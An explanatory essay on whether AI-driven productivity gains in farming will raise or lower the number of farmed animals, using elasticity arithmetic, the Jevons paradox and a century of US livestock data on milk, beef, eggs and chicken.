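# Will AI productivity gains raise or lower the number of farmed animals?

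## The question and what is being counted

The number of animals farmed for food has grown for more than half a century. In 2024, slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), a yearly summary of data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Fish farms kill more animals than that, and shrimp farms kill even more. Artificial intelligence could change these totals a great deal, but people who have thought about it disagree on whether it would raise or lower them.

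AI could increase the number of farmed animals by lowering prices and raising incomes. If a chicken barn becomes cheaper to run, chicken gets cheaper and people buy more of it. If people also get richer, many of them will buy more still. *Meat Consumption and Sustainability* (Parlasca and Qaim, 2022) cites an estimate that meat consumption per person rises with income until about 36,000 international dollars a year, then levels off or falls. Three quarters of people live in countries where the average income is less than half of that.

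The argument that AI will reduce the number of farmed animals depends on substitutes. AI might help chemists find plant-based, fermented or cell-grown foods that are cheaper and taste better than meat, and shoppers might then buy less meat. Other changes could raise or lower the number of animals. When a cow gives more milk or a chicken grows faster, producing a given amount of food takes fewer animals, but the food also gets cheaper, so people buy more of it. This rebound effect can offset some or all of the reduction in animals.

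Open Philanthropy's *What could AI mean for animals?*, a newsletter from a foundation that funds farm animal welfare work, is pessimistic about the near term and somewhat more hopeful about the long run. It is pessimistic because meat companies quickly adopted technologies that raised output, such as antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, but mostly passed over those that would have spared animals pain. It is more hopeful about the long run because an animal's body limits how efficient a farm can get, and food grown from cells avoids that limit. Even if engineers can make such food more efficiently, though, shoppers may not buy it.

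### Which AI

Forecasts in this area often talk past each other because they have different machines in mind.

The AI used on farms today is called precision livestock farming, in which sensors, cameras and software monitor and manage animals continuously. A microphone picks up coughing, for example, or a camera spots a lame cow. *Meat*, a chapter of the ten-year outlook that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes with FAO, describes most of these systems as decision support, meaning that they flag something odd and a person decides what to do. Many are still at or before the first stage of commercial use. In *The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture*, Li describes going to an industry conference in March 2024 expecting a boom and finding farmers with thin margins, worries about data privacy and little interest in troubleshooting. The tools also suit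 cows and pigs better than chickens or fish, since one chicken is worth too little to justify a sensor. This software can reduce costs and losses on the farm, but it has little effect on the incomes of the people who buy the meat.

Transformative AI would be a much larger change. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. For farming, a working definition is AI that does most of the work people now do and so changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. That work includes running barns and slaughterhouses, building new barns, breeding research, and research on replacing animals altogether. Production costs, incomes and substitutes for animal products would therefore all change at once.

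Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. With such a system, the economics of meat may no longer be the main influence on the number of farmed animals. It might work out within months how to grow a steak in a tank, or it might help make today's attitudes to animals permanent. Open Philanthropy describes optimists who expect the first and pessimists who expect the second, and accepts neither view. The outcome would depend heavily on who controls the system and what they want from it, and data on grocery shopping are of little use in predicting that. So a forecast that today's AI tools will lead to more farmed chickens could be correct and still not hold for superintelligence.

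### Deaths, lives and years

"The number of farmed animals" can mean two things. One is animals slaughtered, the number that people kill for food in a year. The other is the standing population, the number alive at one moment. Averaged over a year, the standing population equals the number of animal-years, where an animal-year is one animal living on a farm for one year. If numbers are steady and few animals die early, the measures fit together like this:

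standing population = animals slaughtered per year × average life in years

Suppose a region eats a million chickens a year and each bird takes 56 days to reach slaughter weight. On an average day its barns hold about 153,000 birds (1,000,000 × 56/365). A breeding company then uses AI to develop a bird that reaches the same weight in 42 days. Chicken gets cheaper and people eat 10% more of it, so farmers now slaughter 1.1 million birds a year. But the barns hold only about 127,000 birds on an average day, 17.5% fewer than before.

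Conversely, a law that requires slower-growing breeds raises the number of birds alive at any time for the same amount of meat, which is awkward for reformers because these breeds usually have healthier lives.

Both measures are legitimate. Someone worried mainly about slaughter will count deaths, while someone worried about life in crowded sheds will count animal-years. The choice matters a lot for milk and eggs, because a cow or hen produces food for a year or more before slaughter, and a count of deaths captures little of that time. The world produced 985 million tonnes of milk and 100 million tonnes of eggs in 2024, according to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025).

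### How many animals there are now

The best slaughter figures for land animals come from the FAO, and the charity Four Paws (2026) breaks them down by species. Recent figures for standing populations are harder to find; the World Economic Forum (2019) repeated round numbers from the *Economist* that were already dated. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* covers finfish. The research group Rethink Priorities produced the shrimp estimate, by Daniela Waldhorn and Elisa Autric, and the insect estimate, by Abraham Rowe (2020).

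| Group | Killed per year | Alive at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 78.5 billion (2024) | 19 billion (dated, probably too low) |
| Pigs | 1.5 billion (2024) | 1 billion (dated) |
| Cattle | 333 million, with buffalo (2024) | 1.5 billion (dated) |
| Farmed finfish | 130 billion, range 86–180 billion (2022) | 73–180 billion (2015) |
| Farmed shrimp | 440 billion, range 300–620 billion | about 230 billion |
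| Farmed insects | 1–1.2 trillion raised | 79–94 billion |

Chickens make up nearly nine tenths of the land animals slaughtered each year, and ducks, at 4.2 billion, outnumber pigs, sheep and cattle combined. The gap between species depends on whether we count animals killed or animals alive. Slaughterhouses kill about 236 chickens for every cow or buffalo, but by a rough estimate only about 13 chickens are alive for each one, because meat chickens live for weeks and cattle live for years.

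All of these numbers have flaws. FAO's slaughter totals leave out the male chicks that hatcheries kill because they will never lay eggs (Our World in Data, *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*). Some countries report nothing for some species. Disease can also make the totals misleading. African swine fever led farmers in Asia to cull huge numbers of pigs, and Faunalytics links those culls to a sharp dip in the number of pigs slaughtered in 2019 and 2020, which makes it look as if fewer pigs died.

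For standing figures, FAO asks only for the number of animals present on one day, as near as possible to the start of the year. Our World in Data's *Number of poultry birds* (2026) had to correct the European series because at least Germany, Italy and Spain lacked data for some recent years, which made the continent's flock appear to fluctuate.

Farmed fish are harder to count because FAO records them only by weight. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) estimates their number by dividing each country's output of a species by the likely weight of one fish at slaughter. The weights come from trade and research documents, most of which give a range; barramundi on sale in Asia, for example, mostly weigh 500 to 900 grams. The estimated total for 2019 is therefore also a wide range, 78 to 171 billion. Weights were available for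 91 species, which made up 81% of the tonnage, and the paper extrapolates the rest from other fish. The total also omits fish that died before harvest, so farms hold more fish than it suggests.

Tonnage alone can understate growth in the number of animals killed. According to the same study, farmed fish output rose 6.5-fold by weight between 1990 and 2019, but the number of fish killed rose about ninefold because the average farmed fish became more than a quarter lighter.

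The shrimp and insect estimates come from the same kind of division, and these animals are so small that a modest error in body weight changes the result by billions. The estimates are accurate enough to show that these two groups outnumber all the others in the table, but not to track a change of a few percent from year to year.

### Where the numbers are heading without transformative AI

OECD-FAO's *Agricultural and food markets* sets out the assumptions behind the newest OECD and FAO outlook, which covers 2026 to 2035. They are deliberately conventional: governments keep their current policies, world population reaches 8.8 billion, and average income per head grows by 1.6% in 2026, slightly slower than in 2025. The meat projections include AI as one more set of tools for farms and packing plants, so the outlook is a fair picture of a world in which transformative AI does not arrive by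 2035.

In that world, meat output grows by 12%, or about 43 million tonnes, and poultry supplies two thirds of the increase. Average consumption rises by only 0.7 kg per person, to nearly 30 kg a year, less than half the gain of the previous decade. Most of the growth comes from population growth and from rising incomes in middle-income countries. The OECD expects pig and poultry meat to cost around 20% less on world markets in 2035 than in 2023–2025, after inflation, and beef about 16% less.

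Tonnes of meat have to be converted into numbers of animals. OECD estimates that heavier carcasses will account for 10% of the growth in poultry meat, 28% for pigs and 3% for cattle. The rest has to come from killing more animals. Poultry consumption is projected to rise by 20%, so by a rough calculation slaughterhouses would kill about 18% more birds, or some 15 billion extra a year. The same calculation gives perhaps 45 million extra pigs and about 26 million extra cattle and buffalo, so nearly all the additional land animals killed would be birds.

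The number of animals alive at any one time grows more slowly than output. In the previous edition of the outlook, which UN News (2025) summarised, production of meat, milk and eggs rose by 17% over ten years while livestock inventories rose by 7%. The new edition has the same pattern, as farms in middle-income countries get more from each animal.

Farmed aquatic animal production has passed 100 million tonnes a year for the first time, according to FAO's 2026 fisheries report, covered in Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). OECD's *Fish and other aquatic products for human consumption* projects 121 million tonnes by 2035, an 18% rise, compared with 51% in the previous decade. OECD attributes the slowdown to stricter environmental rules and a shortage of good new sites. It projects that farmed production and wild catch together will reach 216 million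 tonnes in 2035, close to FAO's projection of 214 million for 2034, which is reproduced in Vikaspedia's *State of World Fisheries and Aquaculture*.

About a fifth of the farmed tonnage in 2035 will be mussels, oysters and other molluscs, and a tenth will be shrimps and prawns. If the mix of species and their sizes stayed the same, an 18% rise would mean more than 20 billion extra finfish and around 80 billion extra shrimp a year. These figures are rough because the starting counts are uncertain, but they are far larger than the increase in farmed land animals.

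So in the baseline, the number of farmed animals keeps rising, but more slowly. To bring the number below today's level, AI would have to displace enough animal farming to more than offset that rise. Its effect also depends on what limits growth. If a shortage of good sites limits fish farming, AI that only saves labour will not increase production much.

### Four elasticities

How much AI changes these numbers depends on how strongly buyers and producers react to prices and incomes. Economists express each reaction as an elasticity, a ratio of percentage changes. The values below are round numbers chosen to show the arithmetic.

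- Own-price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity of a product that people buy when its own price rises by 1%, and it is usually negative. At −0.7, a 10% cut in the price of chicken raises chicken sales by about 7%.
- Cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in purchases of one product when the price of another rises by 1%; it is positive for substitutes and negative for things people consume together. If it is 0.1 between beef and plant-based burgers, a 10% cut in the price of the burgers lowers beef sales by about 1%.
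- Income elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when their income rises by 1%. At 0.5, a country that gets 10% richer eats about 5% more meat.
- Supply elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity producers offer when the price they receive rises by 1%. At 2, a 10% fall in the price of pork leads farmers to cut output by about 20%.

These ratios work best for small changes. Transformative AI could plausibly halve prices or triple incomes, and changes that large lie far outside most of the data behind the ratios. The ratios also vary by product. OECD-FAO describe world food demand as increasingly price inelastic, especially in richer countries, so a price cut there sells little extra food overall. Demand for a single meat usually responds more, because shoppers who wouldn't eat more food may still switch from beef to chicken when chicken gets cheaper.

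## How a productivity gain changes the number of animals

Breeding chickens that yield more meat and replacing barn workers with robots both make chicken cheaper. But the first may lower the number of chickens while the second raises it. A short formula shows why.

### The formula

If people eat Q kilograms of chicken in a year and each bird yields y kilograms, farmers need this many birds:

N = Q / y

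For a count of deaths, y is kilograms per animal killed. For a count of animals alive, it is kilograms per animal-year.

Q in turn depends on prices and incomes. Let e be the size of the own-price elasticity (without its minus sign), m average income and n the income elasticity. Suppose also that competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, c. If the elasticities stay constant, the number of animals is proportional to

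c^(−e) · m^n / y

AI could change c, m and y, and their effects multiply. If AI halved the cost of meat and doubled incomes, then with e = 0.7 and n = 0.5 (again round numbers for illustration), people would buy about 2.3 times as much meat (1.62 × 1.41). Farmers would need to get 2.3 times as much meat from each animal to keep the number of animals level. Elasticities work best for small changes, so the examples below use smaller ones.

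### More meat per animal, or fewer workers

Suppose the price of chicken falls by 20%. With e = 0.7, people buy about 17% more, since 0.8^(−0.7) is 1.17.

If the saving comes from labour, each bird still yields the same amount of meat, so the number of birds also rises by 17%. That would be about 13 billion more chickens a year than the 78.5 billion killed in 2024.

Suppose the saving came instead from a bird that yields 25% more meat and costs no more to raise. The cost per kilogram again falls by 20% (1/1.25 = 0.8), and people again buy 17% more. But farmers need about 6.5% fewer birds (1.17/1.25 = 0.935), or 5 billion fewer a year.

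The labour example is a cost-saving gain, which makes food cheaper without changing the number of animals per kilogram. The bigger bird is an animal-saving gain. If an animal-saving gain multiplies y by g and cuts the cost per kilogram in the same proportion, it multiplies the number of animals by g^(e−1), so the number rises only if e is above 1. A cost-saving gain that divides costs by g multiplies the number of animals by g^e, so the number rises whenever e is above zero, even if the response to price is weak.

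Most gains that reduce the number of animals needed for a given output lower costs by a smaller proportion, because bigger animals eat more. If feed is 65% of the cost and a bird eats in proportion to its weight, 25% more meat per bird lowers the cost per kilogram by only 7%. With a price elasticity of demand of e = 0.7, people then buy 5% more meat, and the number of birds falls by 16%. But robots and cheaper feed could lower the price at the same time. If the total price fall exceeds about 27%, the number of birds rises despite the higher yield.

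Some improvements count as animal-saving by one measure and cost-saving by the other:

| Improvement | Food per animal killed | Food per animal-year |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer workers per barn | Same | Same |
| Less feed for the same growth | Same | Same |
| Faster growth to the same weight | Same | Higher |
| Heavier animals at the same age | Higher | Higher |
| Fewer deaths before slaughter | Same | Slightly higher |

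In the earlier example of the 42-day chicken, faster growth raised the number of deaths but lowered the number of birds alive at any one time. A better feed conversion ratio saves feed, but it doesn't reduce the number of animals needed unless they also grow faster or larger.

The effect of new farming technology on deforestation also depends on which input the technology saves. Angelsen and Kaimowitz (1999), in *Can new technologies in agriculture save the forests?*, conclude that farming methods that use a lot of labour tend to reduce forest clearing, while mechanised farming and cattle ranching are much more likely to increase it.

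### Jevons and the furnaces

Economists have argued since the 1860s about whether using a resource more efficiently reduces its total use. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons (1865) argued that better engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal use, although many people hoped they would make the supply last longer. The coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount burned in each. If a blast furnace needs less coal, he reasoned, profits rise and investors build more furnaces. Iron then gets cheaper and people buy more of it, until the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. In Scotland, ironmasters had cut the coal needed per ton of iron to less than a third, and their total coal use had risen tenfold.

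Those figures imply that iron output rose more than thirtyfold. For cheaper iron alone to explain that, the elasticity of demand would have had to be about 3 if coal were the only cost of making iron, and higher still because there were other costs. Other causes, such as railway building, therefore probably account for much of the growth.

Economists measure a rebound effect as the percentage of the expected saving that extra consumption cancels. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) separates direct rebound, which is extra demand for the thing that became cheaper to provide, from indirect effects elsewhere in the economy. A rebound above 100% is called backfire, or the Jevons paradox. In the bigger-chicken example, the number of birds would have fallen by 20% if sales had stayed the same, but it fell by only 6.5%, so the rebound was about two thirds. The 2025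 paper cites an estimate of 87% for energy in Spain's whole economy.

Rebound is easy to confuse with the Jevons paradox. TABLE, a platform for debates about food systems, defines the paradox strictly as a rise in total use of the resource. But the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, in his foreword to *The Jevons Paradox and the Myth of Resource Efficiency Improvements* (Polimeni, Mayumi and colleagues, 2008), rests the paradox on the principle that people consume more of a valued resource when it costs them less. That principle only guarantees some rebound, and a rebound of 5% would satisfy it.

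Some people who worry about farmed animals expect AI to repeat Jevons's pattern. They think cameras will catch disease days earlier, so fewer animals will die before farmers can sell them. Robots will waste less feed, and one worker will be able to look after far more birds. Meat will then become cheaper, so people will buy more and farmers will raise more animals. Total suffering would grow, even though each animal's life might get a little better. Their evidence is that coal, artificial light, driving and synthetic fertiliser all became cheaper, and people then used far more of each.

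These cases are weaker evidence of backfire than they look. Americans drove many more miles after cars became more efficient in the 1970s. But *The rebound effect in road transport*, an analysis of 1,120 estimates from 74 studies, puts the average rebound at 10–12% in the short run and 26–29% in the long run. Drivers kept more than 70% of the fuel saving, so most of the extra driving must have had other causes, such as higher incomes and the growth of suburbs. The use of light and fertiliser grew as population and incomes also grew, and the raw totals don't separate those causes from the effect of price. Synthetic nitrogen was also a nearly new product in 1900, so its growth shows how large the market for a cheap new product can become, not what happens when people use an old one more efficiently.

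Jevons made an exception for coal burned in homes, about a third of the total, where he thought most of the coal people saved would stay saved. Eating is arguably more like heating a house than like making iron, since there is a limit to how much anyone wants to eat. But demand for meat has more room to grow than demand for food in general, because meat can replace other foods and many people in poorer countries can't afford as much meat as they would like.

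But the argument that AI will increase the number of farmed animals doesn't depend on backfire. In Jevons's example, the improvement reduced the coal needed to make iron but not the number of furnaces, so any growth in iron sales meant more furnaces. Similarly, when AI saves labour or feed but each animal yields the same amount of meat, any growth in meat sales means more animals. If shoppers responded to cheaper meat as weakly as drivers respond to cheaper fuel (e = 0.29), a 20% price cut from saved labour would still mean about 7% more animals. If the same price cut came from 25% more meat per animal, there would be about 15% fewer. So the argument holds for most of what sensors and robots do in a barn, but it fails for breeding that raises yields, unless demand is much more responsive than in any of these examples.

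### From the farm to the shop

A 20% cut in farm costs lowers the shop price by less than the 20% assumed so far, because shoppers also pay for slaughter, packing, transport and running the shop. If farm costs make up 40% of the price, the shop price falls by 8% at most, and by less if companies with few competitors keep part of the saving. If the price falls by the full 8%, people buy about 6% more.

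Farm costs are only part of the shop price, so a given percentage cut in farm costs lowers the shop price by a smaller percentage and increases sales less. A cost-saving gain therefore has less effect on the number of animals, while an animal-saving gain reduces the number further, because the extra yield per animal stays the same but the extra sales shrink. The Jevons paradox also becomes less likely. In *Implications of Agricultural Productivity for Global Cropland Use and GHG Emissions*, Hertel (2012) proved a version of the condition for this paradox for land: an innovation that makes all inputs equally more productive increases land use only if the elasticity of demand at the farm gate is above 1. When farm costs are 40% of the shop price, the elasticity in the shop would have to be above about 2.5.

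Today's farm sensors don't affect the rest of the supply chain. Transformative AI would also do the work in slaughterhouses, trucks and shops. Nearly all of the gains there would be cost-saving, so much of this damping would disappear.

Limits on production weaken the effect as well. Suppose costs fall by a small percentage x, and the supply elasticity is s. If the price changes by P percent, producers offer s(P + x) percent more, because a lower cost is worth as much to them as a higher price. Buyers want −eP percent more. Setting the two equal gives a price fall of x · s/(s+e) and a rise in quantity of

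e · x · s/(s+e)

Without a limit on supply, quantity would rise by e · x. The limit multiplies this effect by s/(s+e), which is 0.74 when s = 2 and e = 0.7. Hertel's equations give the same factor for an animal-saving gain that cuts costs in proportion, so a limit on supply reduces the fall in animal numbers as well as the rise.

Here is what each change does to the 20% example, taken separately:

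| Assumption | Saving from labour | Saving from 25% more meat per animal |
|---|---|---|
| Shop price falls by the full 20% | +17% animals | −6.5% animals |
| Farm costs are 40% of the shop price | +6% | −15% |
| Supply elasticity is 2 | +12% | −5% |

The supply elasticity, s, depends on which inputs are scarce. In Hertel's model, the wider economy sets the long-run price of labour, machinery and other bought inputs, so land is the main constraint. In that case, s is at least the elasticity of land supply divided by land's share of costs. If land is a tenth of costs and its supply elasticity is 0.3, s is at least 3. Chicken barns take up little land, although growing the feed requires cropland. In fish farming, a shortage of good sites keeps s lower.

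The effect of a productivity gain also depends on how long producers have had to adjust. *How much does consumption affect production?*, a blog post about eating less meat, argues that estimates based on short-run elasticities are misleading and that production follows consumption roughly one for one in the long run. A LessWrong commenter on the post agreed that long-run supply is usually very elastic, but added that someone would have to measure it for each industry. AI that could build barns quickly and cheaply would let production adjust sooner.

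### When people want less meat

The same factor also limits how much alternative proteins can reduce meat consumption. If some shoppers switch to plant-based chicken, the price of real chicken falls and some other shoppers buy more of it. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* calculates the net effect from the slopes of the supply and demand curves. For a small change, the final fall in consumption is the original fall in demand multiplied by s/(s+e).

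The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated how much total consumption falls when one person gives up an animal product. *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (Tomasik 2009) reproduces their figures from a draft of their book on farm animal welfare. When one person gives up a pound of milk, total consumption falls by 0.56 pounds. The figure is 0.68 pounds for beef, 0.74 for pork and 0.76 for chicken, and giving up one egg lowers total consumption by 0.91 eggs. By these estimates, a new product that took away 10% of the demand for chicken would cut chicken production by 7.6%.

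These figures treat one product at a time. When only chicken gets cheaper, some buyers switch to it from beef and pork. If alternatives pulled people away from all meats at once, no meat would become cheaper relative to the others, and fewer buyers would come back, so e would be lower. With s = 2, a fall in e from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the factor from 0.74 to 0.87. Feed prices have the opposite effect. *Some Economic Benefits and Costs of Vegetarianism* (Lusk and Norwood, 2009) found that a large shift away from meat would significantly lower the price of corn, which would make the remaining animals cheaper to feed.

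The damping applies to both cheaper production and lost demand. If the supply of chicken is very elastic, cheaper barns cause nearly the full increase in chickens, and lost demand causes nearly the full decrease. If supply is inelastic, both effects are weak.

### When some farms get the technology first

All of this assumes that every farm adopts the technology at once. If only one region does, its farmers can take sales from farmers elsewhere, so they face a much more elastic demand than the world as a whole. In Hertel's model, that elasticity is

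(e + (1 − a) · s) / a

where a is the region's share of world output, e is the world's demand elasticity and s is the supply elasticity of farms elsewhere. For a region with a tenth of world output, e = 0.7 and s = 2, it comes to 25. Even an animal-saving gain would then increase the number of animals in that region, because 25 is far above 1. Meanwhile, farms in other places would shrink. A study of that region alone would seem to confirm the Jevons paradox, whatever happened to the world total.

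The world total can rise too if the region starts out with low yields, because each extra tonne it produces takes many animals and displaces a tonne from farms that needed fewer. If farmers everywhere respond to prices in the same way, then with the same elasticities, Hertel's condition, applied to animals instead of land, implies that a small animal-saving gain would raise the world total when the region's output per animal is below 90% of the world average. His own example, on cropland, suggests that innovation in Sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America could raise emissions from land use worldwide. Milk yields per cow differ greatly between countries, so for milk the order in which farmers get AI could matter as much as the size of the gain.

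### A model of the whole world

*Agricultural productivity and greenhouse gas emissions* (Valin and colleagues, 2013) uses GLOBIOM, a computer model of the world's farms and forests, to study how much the cost of higher yields matters. In its main scenario, developing countries close half the gap between actual and potential crop yields by 2050. They also close a quarter of the gap with rich countries in how efficiently cattle, sheep and goats turn feed into food. The paper then compares three ways of reaching the same yields.

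In the high-input version, farmers pay for more fertiliser, machinery and labour, so food gets only somewhat cheaper. Another version has similar costs but needs no extra synthetic fertiliser for crops. In the "Free-Tech" version, new technology raises yields at no extra cost to farmers. This is an increase in total factor productivity, meaning more output from the same inputs. Of the three versions, it is the closest to what AI might bring.

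| Version | Emissions saved in 2050 (million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year) | Extra food per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| High-input | 456 | 144 kcal |
| No extra synthetic fertiliser | 628 | about 144 kcal |
| Free-Tech | 325 | 287 kcal |

Free-Tech saves only about half as much as the version without extra fertiliser, because cheaper food leads people to eat more. With demand held fixed, it would have saved 1,587 million tonnes, so the rebound is about 80%. When Valin and colleagues made demand 50% more responsive to price, the saving fell to 86 million tonnes and the rebound rose to about 95%.

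Emissions are only a rough guide to animal numbers, but one run of the high-input version includes livestock numbers. In that run, crop yields rose while livestock efficiency stayed on its old trend. The higher yields were a cost-saving gain that made feed more plentiful and meat cheaper, so the number of livestock increased by 2%. When only livestock efficiency improved, emissions fell by 371 million tonnes, partly because farmers needed fewer animals for each unit of food.

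The researchers chose the demand elasticities themselves, so the model can't show how strongly real shoppers would respond to prices. It also keeps chicken and pig farming efficiency on its existing trend, because Valin and colleagues saw much less room for poorer countries to catch up there. The extra livestock gains therefore apply only to cattle, sheep and goats, which are a small share of the land animals that people kill for food.

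## What a century of intensification did to animal numbers

American farming is a good test of this arithmetic, because US farmers intensified early and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) kept counting their animals. Intensification brought animal-saving gains, as breeders and feed companies got more food out of each animal, and cost-saving gains, as indoor barns and machines let fewer people look after more animals. *The Future of Meat*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological answers to environmental problems, attributes part of the move indoors to labour shortages after the Second World War.

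The results differed between products. The US has fewer than half as many dairy cows as it did in 1950, but about ten times as many meat chickens.

| US product | Period | Output | Output per animal-year | Animals alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 1950–2025 | × 2.0 | × 4.6 | × 0.43 |
| Beef | 1976–2013 | × 1.0 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 |
| Eggs | 1965–2025 | × 1.6 | × 1.3 | × 1.2 |
| Chicken meat | 1950–2024 | × 31 | × 3.1 | × 10 |

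The periods differ because comparable counts don't go back equally far for every product.

### Milk and beef

In 1950, about 22 million American cows gave 52.6 billion kg of milk. In 2007, about 9 million gave 83.9 billion kg, nearly four times as much per cow. The US population doubled over those years, so output per person fell by about a fifth even though milk got cheaper. Any extra demand from lower prices was too small to keep consumption per person from falling, and the herd shrank by 13 million.

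The herd has since stopped shrinking. USDA's *Milk Production, Disposition, and Income 2025 Summary* (2026) reports an average of 9.5 million cows in 2025, each producing about 11,000 kg of milk. USDA data show that milk per cow rose by 7.2% between 2016 and 2025 and total milk by 9.0%, so the number of cows rose by 1.8%. The dairy herd is now the largest since 1993, according to the University of Tennessee's *Cattle Economics*, which cites strong milk prices and the price of calves. A day-old calf from a dairy cow and a beef bull sells for more than $1,000. All Ag News' *U.S. Dairy Expansion Continues With Strong Export Growth* also cites export demand. The formula N = Q/y accounts only for milk, but when a cow's calf is worth that much as beef, keeping more cows can be profitable even if milk sales are flat.

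The number of dairy cows killed per litre of milk has fallen by less than the number alive per litre, because farmers now replace their cows at a younger age.

The US must have more beef cattle now than in 1950, although its total herd is about the same size after 75 years of productivity gains. USDA's *Cattle* (2026) counts 86.2 million cattle of all kinds, the smallest herd since 1951 according to Pro Farmer's *U.S. Cattle Inventory Hits 75-Year Low at 86.2 Million Head* (2026). That total includes dairy animals, and there are about 12 million fewer dairy cows than in 1950.

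The cattle herd also grew substantially before it shrank. *The U.S. Broiler Industry*, a 1988 USDA report by Lasley, Jones and colleagues, gives beef consumption as 29 kg per person in 1955 and 43 kg in 1976. Consumption then fell. In 2013, the US produced about as much beef as in 1976, with 10 million fewer cattle slaughtered and a herd almost 40 million smaller. The average carcass was 23% heavier, and cattle reached slaughter weight sooner. Ranchers in the 1950s kept a steer for two or three years, but by the early 2000s many sent theirs to slaughter at 14 to 16 months.

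Those 37 years are the closest the US record comes to a clean test of an animal-saving gain, because output hardly changed. The number of animals fell roughly as the formula predicts. But output stayed level only because the population grew by 45% while Americans ate about 40% less beef per person, many of them replacing it with chicken.

### Eggs

The egg flock seems at first to have shrunk like the dairy herd. In 1950, USDA counted 481 million chickens other than broilers (young chickens raised for meat), and the country produced 56 billion eggs. In 2015, a little over 300 million hens laid 87 billion eggs for sale. On those figures, the number of birds kept per egg produced annually fell by almost 60%.

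The 1950 figure, though, covers every chicken that wasn't a broiler, including birds too young to lay, while the 2015 figure covers only hens that were laying eggs for sale. A comparison starting in 1965 is fairer. Hens laid 65 billion eggs that year, at 216.5 each, which implies about 300 million layers. USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2025) reports 368 million layers in November 2025, and USDA's *Poultry* (2026) reports production of 105 billion eggs that year. Since 1965, then, the number of eggs per hen has risen by about a third, and the flock has grown by more than a fifth.

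If layers made up the same share of the flock in 1950 as in 1965, there were about 390 million layers in 1950, slightly more than today. Producing an egg would then take half as many hen-years now as it did in 1950. Some of today's layers supply the chicken meat industry. About one egg in seven is a hatching egg, and nine tenths of those become broilers.

Demand for eggs responds weakly to price, at least in the short run. In 2025, after bird flu had killed many laying hens, farmers produced 4% fewer eggs and received about 54% more for each one. That implies an own-price elasticity below 0.1 in magnitude over a single year. When demand responds this weakly, getting more eggs from each hen mostly reduces the number of hens, unless the human population or exports grow.

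### Chicken

Until the 1940s, most of the chickens Americans ate were surplus cockerels or old hens from egg farms. The broiler industry started almost by accident in 1923, when a hatchery sent Cecile Steele, a farmer in Delaware, 500 chicks instead of the 50 she had ordered, and she raised most of them and sold them for meat. US farmers produced 34 million broilers in 1934 and, according to Lasley and colleagues, 631 million in 1950. (Another USDA count gives 487 million for 1950, which would make the later growth larger.) In 2025, US farmers produced 9.4 billion, according to *Production Head and Live Weight*, a table from the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association.

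Each broiler chicken now lives a shorter life and yields more meat. According to the National Chicken Council's *1925 to Present*, a broiler took 70 days to reach 1.4 kg in 1950 and 47 days to reach 3.0 kg in 2024. Time on the farm per kilogram of live weight therefore fell from 50 days to 16.

Multiplying birds by days gives the standing population:

- 1950: 631 million × 70/365 = 121 million alive
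- 2024: 9.33 billion × 47.4/365 = 1.21 billion alive

Since 1950, the number of US broilers killed has risen about fifteenfold and the number alive tenfold. The US population has slightly more than doubled, so there are now about four and a half times as many live broilers per American.

Most of the faster growth came from breeding. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* compared a 1957-type bird with a 2001 commercial breed, on the feeds of both years. At 42 days, the 2001 feed made the older breed only 7% heavier, while the modern breed weighed about four times as much as the older one when both ate the 1957 feed. Breeding of this kind is an animal-saving gain. It would have cut the number of chickens alive at any one time by two thirds if sales had stayed level, but output rose thirty-one-fold by live weight.

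Counting only broilers slightly overstates the growth in chicken farming, because broilers partly replaced the cockerels and old hens that people used to eat. Between 1955 and 2025, broiler production rose 8.6-fold, while production of all chickens rose 6.5-fold.

The broiler boom has also slowed a great deal. From 2008 to 2025, live weight rose by 23% but the number of broilers rose by only 4%, because nearly all the extra meat came from heavier birds. By a rough calculation, the number alive at one time rose by about 2% from 2008 to 2024. USDA reported in 2014 that growth was stalling, and attributed this to slower growth in population, in chicken eaten per person and in exports.

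### Why Americans ate so much more chicken

Chicken became much cheaper. According to USDA's *U.S. Broiler Industry Structure* (2002), farmers got 36 cents a pound for live broilers in 1948 and 39.3 cents in 2001. After inflation, that is a fall of about 85%. Lasley and colleagues found that the real retail price fell by two thirds between 1955 and 1987, while consumption of young chicken rose from 6.3 to 27.4 kg per person. On average, a 10% fall in price went with a 13% rise in consumption. They warn that this isn't a price elasticity, because incomes, other prices and much else changed too. Consumption of all chicken, including old hens, only about tripled, so even the raw relationship is weaker than the figures for young chicken suggest.

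Chicken also became cheaper relative to beef. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk reports in *Why the rise in demand for chicken?* that a pound of beef cost about 2.5 times as much as a pound of chicken in the early 1970s and more than four times as much by 2017. USDA also describes a relative decline, but a steeper one that is hard to reconcile with Lusk's figures, with chicken falling from half the price of beef in 1960 to about a sixth in 1977.

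Other things besides price also changed. Doctors and newspapers warned about the fat in red meat. Companies sold 83% of broilers whole in 1962 but only about a fifth by 1987, as cut-up pieces and products such as patties replaced whole birds. Fast-food chains put chicken on the menu. USDA's *Changing Structure of Global Food Consumption and Trade* (2001) reports that the share of American women with jobs outside the home rose from 40% in 1970 to almost 60%, which left families less time to cook a beef roast.

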